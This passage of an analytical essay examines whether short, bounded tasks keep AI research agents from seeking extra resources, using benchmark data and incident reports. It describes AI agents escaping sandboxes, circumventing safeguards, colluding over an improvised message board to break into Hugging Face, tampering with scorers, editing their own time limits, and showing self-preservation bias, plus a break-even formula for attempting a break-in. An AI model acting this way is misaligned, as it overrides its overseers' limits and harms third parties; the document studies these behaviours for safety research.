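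The dates are unreliable for reasons that better statistics can't fix. METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so a six-month task is more than 60 times longer than the longest of them. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The fitted curve can be extended to any task length, and it gives Opus 4.5 a 4% chance of completing a 1,000-hour project, although METR never tested the model on a project like that.

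An error in the starting point would affect the dates less than an error in the trend. If the true horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower than 16 hours, the dates move by about five months at a four-month doubling time. An error in the trend would accumulate over all six doublings. ErnestScribbler describes a possible source of trend error that METR's published data can't rule out. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make those tasks look too short compared with easy ones, which could change the estimated doubling time.

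Requiring higher reliability adds further delay. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, as measured by METR, is about four hours, two doublings below its 50% horizon. If both horizons double every four months, models would be able to complete a six-month programme 80% of the time eight months after they could do so 50% of the time. A laboratory might still find that too unreliable, since one programme in five would fail.

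Longer tasks would help, and the November update includes some. But timing three people on one 1,000-hour task would cost $450,000 in wages at $150 an hour, so measurements at that length will probably rely for a long time on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

### Research that a computer can't score

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In its FAQ, METR says that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges: none of the tasks involves interacting with other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

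Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. This seems too strong for the 200 experiments, which are mostly programming with a measurable result, but it is much closer to the truth for the coordinator, who has to share processors with other teams and live with poor decisions for months. A long time horizon is weak evidence that an agent could do the coordinator's job, and no evidence about whether it would hoard the processors.

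Two of the tasks in METR's November update come closer to the coordinator's work. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers judged the tests and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

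Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap. It has worked best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer immediately. Nobody can check the choice of a research direction until much later, so a coordinator is harder to train this way.

METR has also compared what people and agents achieve in research for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people produce equal improvements. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR applied the metric to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, which closely resembles the laboratory's search for cheaper training. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, but stressed that the estimate was very uncertain.

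Six models each worked on a version of the project that people had already improved 78 times, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

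On these figures, a laboratory would benefit from using an agent for a few quick improvements and then going back to human researchers. But the contest is a hard test for agents, because the easy improvements had already been made before they started. Agents might be better suited to the laboratory's early experiments.

### What developers report about their own research

Benchmarks leave out much of the confusion of real work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish internal results on actual research tasks, but they choose what to measure, and outsiders can't check most of the results.

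At OpenAI's October success rate of 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, agents would complete about 70 of the laboratory's 200 eight-hour experiments alone and would need human help with the other 130. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Across task lengths, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users.

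The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure greatly exaggerates what agents can do in practice. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

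Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task by how long it would take a new employee or outside contractor. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time, and Naam mentions estimates of up to a tenfold difference. That would reduce METR's 16 hours to 1.6 hours for an insider. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is not far above 1.6 hours, so the two kinds of evidence disagree much less at 50% success than at 80%.

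Naam's case about growth is harder to judge because, as agents improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length. That would hold down the measured success rate even if the agents were improving quickly. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out much of the vagueness of researchers' tasks. For the laboratory, Naam's figures are probably better for estimating how often someone will have to step in, while METR's are probably better for judging whether agents are improving.

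### Faster research without handing it over

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company before publishing their findings on 5 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to the use of AI in research, though with significant uncertainty.

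Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that increases in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both could be partly right, because companies can also spend more on staff and experiments.

Anthropic told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. If so, a company can nearly double its pace while people still direct the research. This somewhat supports the premise that laboratories can do useful work without an agent that holds a months-long goal. It doesn't show that short, separately rewarded episodes would be enough, because a developer can train an assistant with any reward horizon. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

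Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. For an earlier assessment, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's involvement makes these figures more credible than a company's claims alone, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

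Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research Claude leads. thezvi quotes him as projecting that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. This is earlier than most of the dates METR's trend gives for six-month tasks. The two measures can differ because an agent could lead a large share of research by completing many short projects, without being able to finish a long one.

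### When the coordinator becomes the expensive part

Longer time horizons can affect an agent's incentives even if its goal stays the same. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a three-hour break-in to extra computing equipment would succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and that a failure costs only the three hours. The attempt is then worthwhile if

H > k(1 + qb)/(qb)

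where H is the goal horizon, k the preparation time and b the speed-up. With a 25% speed-up, the break-even point is 123 hours if the chance of success is 10%, 27 hours if it is 50%, and about 16 hours if it is 90%. An agent with a 40-hour goal would therefore leave the equipment alone at the lowest of these chances but have a reason to try at the other two. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so a longer time horizon may well come with a higher q.

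The laboratory's incentives change as well. OpenAI's researchers already value their coding agents highly. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. When asked separately about staff, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team.

Suppose a laboratory runs 200 experiments, and a person needs half an hour to choose each one and two hours to rescue each one that fails. Choosing them takes 100 hours in total. If agents complete 35% of the experiments alone, rescuing the others takes 260 hours, so the laboratory would save the most time by making its agents more reliable. If they complete 80%, rescues take only 80 hours, and choosing experiments becomes the larger part of the human work. At 95%, choosing experiments makes up five sixths of that work. Better agents thus make it more attractive to automate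 the coordinator, who chooses the experiments, even if the agents have improved only at running individual experiments.

Whether automating the coordinator would save money depends on how well the AI system chooses experiments. The laboratory would save 100 hours of researchers' time, worth $15,000 at $150 an hour. If the AI coordinator wasted 20 more experiments than a person would, and each used $500 of computing, the laboratory would still save $5,000 overall. At $1,000 per experiment, it would lose $5,000. Programmes with cheap experiments are therefore likely to get AI coordinators first, possibly long before METR can measure whether an agent can complete a six-month task.

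## What research agents have done in bounded and long runs

Developers have seen agents take extra time, access and computing power without permission. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether short runs prevent such behaviour, but the same action usually has several possible explanations. An agent that breaks into another team's machine may only be trying to finish its task, or to get a high score by any means. It may have received conflicting instructions, or lost track of one it received hours earlier. It may also have a beyond-episode goal, such as keeping the machine for later experiments.

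One way to tell these apart is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour becomes less common:

| Explanation | Change that should make the behaviour less common |
|---|---|
| Pursuit of the assigned task | Open an authorised route to the same result |
| Conflicting instructions | State which instruction takes priority |
| Forgotten instructions | Repeat the instruction late in the run |
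| Score-seeking | Convince the agent that the action cannot affect its score |
| Beyond-episode goal | Make sure that nothing the agent gains outlasts the episode |

Incident reports rarely include such comparisons, but their details can still count for or against an explanation.

### A research agent that extended its time limit

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported an early case involving The AI Scientist, its automated research system described at the beginning. The company had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the agent sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and a person had to step in.

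More running time is a classic instrumental subgoal, but the agent's assigned task is enough to explain why it raised the limit, without any long-term plan. Its job was to get experiments to finish, it had permission to edit the code, and the limit was a number in that code. Programmers often raise time limits for the same reason. A short episode may not remove the incentive to get more time, since the extra time was useful within the same experiment. Sakana could have prevented the edit by keeping the limit somewhere the agent couldn't change it.

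### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. When a limited group of staff began using it under monitoring, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed.

One incident happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which the aim was to use as few training steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments in training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's own instructions tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment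 and then published its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on submitting.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions cited it, including one by an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. Ending the model's run would not have undone this, because others had already used the result in their research.

Conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to post on GitHub. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested a similar explanation in 2025 for an experiment in which models working on maths problems sabotaged a shutdown. But a conflict over where to post does not explain why the model spent an hour escaping its environment. The block was a further sign that it did not have permission, and it could have stopped and asked. It seems most likely that the model treated the GitHub submission as part of its task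 and the block as another technical problem. A hidden long-term goal would add little to this explanation.

In another task, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When a safeguard blocked it, the model found a way around the safeguard and openly described this aim to the user and in its reasoning, so it had clearly not forgotten the restriction. Copying a solution is better suited to passing a test than to solving a problem, so score-seeking explains this case better than it explains the publication on GitHub. An agent hiding a long-term goal would have had good reason to be less open.

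Forgetting does seem to matter in other long runs. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. If an agent had a 1% chance per hour of losing track of a rule about shared processors, the chance that it had lost the rule would be about 8% after eight hours and 82% after a week. Short episodes would help even if they didn't change the agent's incentives, because each new run would start with the rule in its context. Repeating the rule during a long run might help just as much.

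### The pause and the restored access

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these incidents. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model further and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, since individually acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the session until the user has reviewed it.

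To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource it had been using was gone. It began exploring its user's other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into colleagues' machines. OpenAI saw no good reason for it to do this. In another, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it tried to end every process it was allowed to end on that machine, but the command timed out before taking effect.

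The model's exploration of colleagues' machines looks more like resource-seeking than the publication did. It began when a resource was missing, so the model may have been looking for a replacement, but that would not explain why it looked in places it should not have searched. OpenAI gives too little detail to tell whether the search was careless or more deliberate. The replay is an imperfect test of the safeguards because the model may not have repeated its original behaviour.

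OpenAI then restored limited access. In July, several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

A one-hour limit on runs might have prevented the publication on GitHub, but only if no later run had continued the search. The limit might not stop a faster model. The comparison with earlier models does not isolate the effect of run length, because the new model was both more capable and more persistent.

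### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July, the day it published this account, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of cyberattack skills. Each agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best.

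METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs events from 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared software store as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

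Many of these agents had a task that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the weaknesses. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a model would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without an exploit. They spent days trying to deceive or tamper with this scorer, although OpenAI was not running such a check.

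METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI says more simply that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's account seems more convincing because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. In both accounts, the agents were seeking a score. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the reading, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably.

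Forgotten instructions probably don't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The prompt clearly allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and they discussed this rule at length. They also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Conflicting instructions may have contributed, because agents on the board sent each other requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

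### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the agents' behavior is harder to explain as each agent seeking its own score. Several ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended.

An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do the last of these. An agent that did it must have had a goal that included something after the episode, even if only the success of other agents. METR found that the agents thought the research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI traces the habit to training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. Some agents then learned to use improvised channels too, even when the tool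 was unavailable, and training also reinforced this.

The sacrifices were often small, because many volunteers believed the imagined scorer would disqualify them anyway for having already seen their flag. Their behaviour is fairly weak evidence of a strong goal extending beyond the episode, but it suggests that separately scored episodes can produce agents that care about each other's results.

Self-preservation is mostly missing from the record. Agents crashed or ended their own runs to help the group. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newly launched agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then directed hundreds of others. This fits Bostrom's point that the goal can matter more to a software agent than the survival of its own process. A laboratory that watched only for resistance to shutdown would have missed the attack.

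### Whether the incident refutes the case for short tasks

Every agent had one task, a limited budget and a score at the end, yet hundreds of them took part in a break-in. The incident refutes the simplest version of the case, that an agent with a bounded task has no use for other people's computers.

The impossible tasks help to explain why a limited horizon did not prevent this. In the earlier break-even calculation, an agent that took a detour gave up the progress it would otherwise have made. On an impossible task, normal work achieves nothing, so the agent gives up no progress by taking the detour. If there is also no penalty, any chance of success makes the detour worthwhile for an eight-hour agent as well as a six-month one, as long as it has time to finish.

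Research agents can easily end up in the same position. In May, an OpenAI agent in training couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the shared store asking other agents to upload it. In the laboratory's programme, experiment 40 might depend on a dataset that someone has moved. An agent that can earn a good score only by finishing would have a reason to search other teams' machines for the dataset.

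The incident is much weaker evidence against short runs. OpenAI gave some agents enough budget to work for many days, and about 65 hours passed between the creation of the main board and the first time an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. With an eight-hour limit, every run that started when the board was created would have ended long before then. But the board would have remained, and new agents could have continued from its notes, as one did after about ten hours. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Short runs would therefore not have made much difference without proper isolation.

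The incident also did not test myopic reward, because OpenAI had trained the models by rewarding results. OpenAI found that one model probed its surroundings more often over part of that training. In one example, a task required a post on a website to show a certain time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. Training on outcomes can thus reinforce the unauthorised use of access when it is useful within a single episode. MONA does not prevent this kind of single-step hack.

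All this fits Shah's default prediction of score-seeking agents. That may be reassuring about AI takeover, but it is less reassuring for a company whose servers could help an agent score well on someone else's test.

OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often agents compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, running the agents with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This change had nothing to do with episode length, so the laboratory should probably improve its instructions before it relies on shorter episodes.

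### Controlled tests of useful shortcuts

Controlled tests are better than incidents for distinguishing between explanations, because an incident involves many conditions at once. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Several resemble the laboratory's situation. In one, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline and could use an account with higher privileges. In another, it has to save a training run that a cost control is about to end and could disable the control. In a third, it could cover a budget shortfall with another team's credits.

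Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, which makes 168 samples per model and 1,680 across all ten. A program checked the state of the machine after each attempt. The models took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate. Converted from percentages into counts, they look like this:

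| Version of the task | Shortcuts taken in 210 samples |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 |
| The same, but the rule against the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless almost stopped agents from taking it. This is good evidence that they took it because it helped with the task, not out of habit. It doesn't show that usefulness leads agents to break rules, because neither version had a rule to break. The blocked route is better evidence on rule-breaking, and it resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Telling agents that success was critical had no effect.

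Vague rules raised the count from four to 14, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation accounts for some of the behaviour. It can't account for most of the behaviour when the route is blocked, because the rule is clear in that case. In the transcripts, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 83 clear cases of an agent taking a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of them, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits. The agents are unlikely to have forgotten the limits in tasks this short, although opening a document doesn't prove that a model understood it.

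A small follow-up tested possible remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. The laboratory could similarly let an agent end experiment 40 by reporting that the dataset is missing, and give the report a decent score if it is justified. The agent would then have less to gain from searching elsewhere.

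These tests can provide little evidence about long-term goals because the shortcut nearly always helped with a task that would soon end. The exception is a customer support task in which agents could leave hidden notes for future sessions, but it was not among the three tasks that produced 73 of the 86 cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users and leave longer horizons to future work.

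### Reinforcement learning on short, checkable problems

Reinforcement learning might make a model more inclined to seek power even if nobody gives it a long-term goal. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested for this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with seven billion parameters. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers had saved at different stages of training and released. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed signs of behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself or hiding what it was doing.

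| Stage of training | Answers judged to show such behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| RLVR, final version | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

The rate rose before RLVR began, peaked early in it and then fell to less than half its starting level. In a version with 32 billion parameters, the rate also fell, from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end, though the team did not test the stages in between.

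This offers some support for the premise that short, separately rewarded tasks do not reinforce instrumental subgoals, because a model has little reason to gather resources when it is rewarded for a correct proof or program. It seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that probing increased during training. The likely explanation is that OpenAI's agents worked on real machines and sometimes earned rewards by misusing them, while a model solving a maths problem has no machine to misuse. If so, short training tasks protect against these subgoals only when taking extra resources does not raise the score.

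The measurements are fairly weak, however. The judge scored what the model wrote, not what it did. Some scenarios are worded so that the model is practically told to show the behaviour, such as one with a question about "steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A high score may therefore reflect obedience. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words. If later checkpoints used more of that space for reasoning, they may have had less room to describe a plan. And since the study did not compare short training tasks with long ones, it can't show that short tasks caused the decline.

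### Models asked about their own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models on decisions about replacing an AI system. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each comparing a system in use with a new one that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model decided every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. They counted a pair of decisions as self-preserving when the model chose to keep the current system in the first role but replace it in the second, although the scores were the same in both roles.

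Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering. When biased models played the current system, they often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

As a control, the models also judged scenarios as outsiders. Their decisions when playing the replacement mostly agreed with these neutral judgements, but the most biased models decided differently when playing the current system, which faced removal. The bias therefore came mainly from playing the current system.

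It is less clear that this has much to do with instrumental reasoning. Replacement would not have interrupted a task the models were doing, and their choices had no consequences for them. A model may defend the current system simply because the prompt gave it that role. Instructions also had a strong effect. When the prompt told one Qwen model to accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%. In a related version that reasons at length first, the rate fell from 33.2% to 3.2%.

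More reasoning generally reduced the bias. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 69.8% with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot. If the bias came from careful planning, more reasoning might have strengthened it. However, models that reason more may also be better at recognising a test. Telling the models that the scenario was an evaluation lowered the rate by 13.5 points for the reasoning Qwen model but raised it slightly for the other version.

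A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgement either. In another test, which used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any model, even one with worse scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it too deferential. A laboratory deciding whether to renew its AI coordinator would do better to ask a model that has no role in the decision.

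### No test of length alone

None of these studies varies the horizon while holding the task fixed. OpenAI came closest with ExploitGym, where it varied how much reasoning its agents were allowed. It found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and eventually join the message board. But a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board by chance and to discover that its task is impossible. The increase could therefore occur without any change in the agent's goals or how far ahead it plans.

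The MONA experiments changed the reward horizon on fixed tasks, but only in a small grid world and two-step exercises. None of the studies described here did the same with research agents, or varied their run length or goal horizon separately.

The laboratory could test the effect of the stated aim with a single eight-hour experiment. It would tell some agents that the work ends with the experiment, and others that the experiment is number 40 of 200. Everything else would be the same, including the tools, the scoring and a set of idle processors that belong to another team. Any difference in how often agents took the processors would then come from the stated aim. To test the effect of run length, the laboratory would give some agents eight hours and others 80, but count only what they did in the first eight, so that longer runs did not provide more opportunities to take the processors. Repeating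 the rules at regular intervals would reduce the effect of agents forgetting them.

Such a test would need many runs if misbehaviour is rare. If agents took the processors about 2% of the time, as in the basic version of *Instrumental Choices*, the laboratory would need about 1,200 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If the official route were blocked and the rate started at 18%, about 95 runs per group would be enough.
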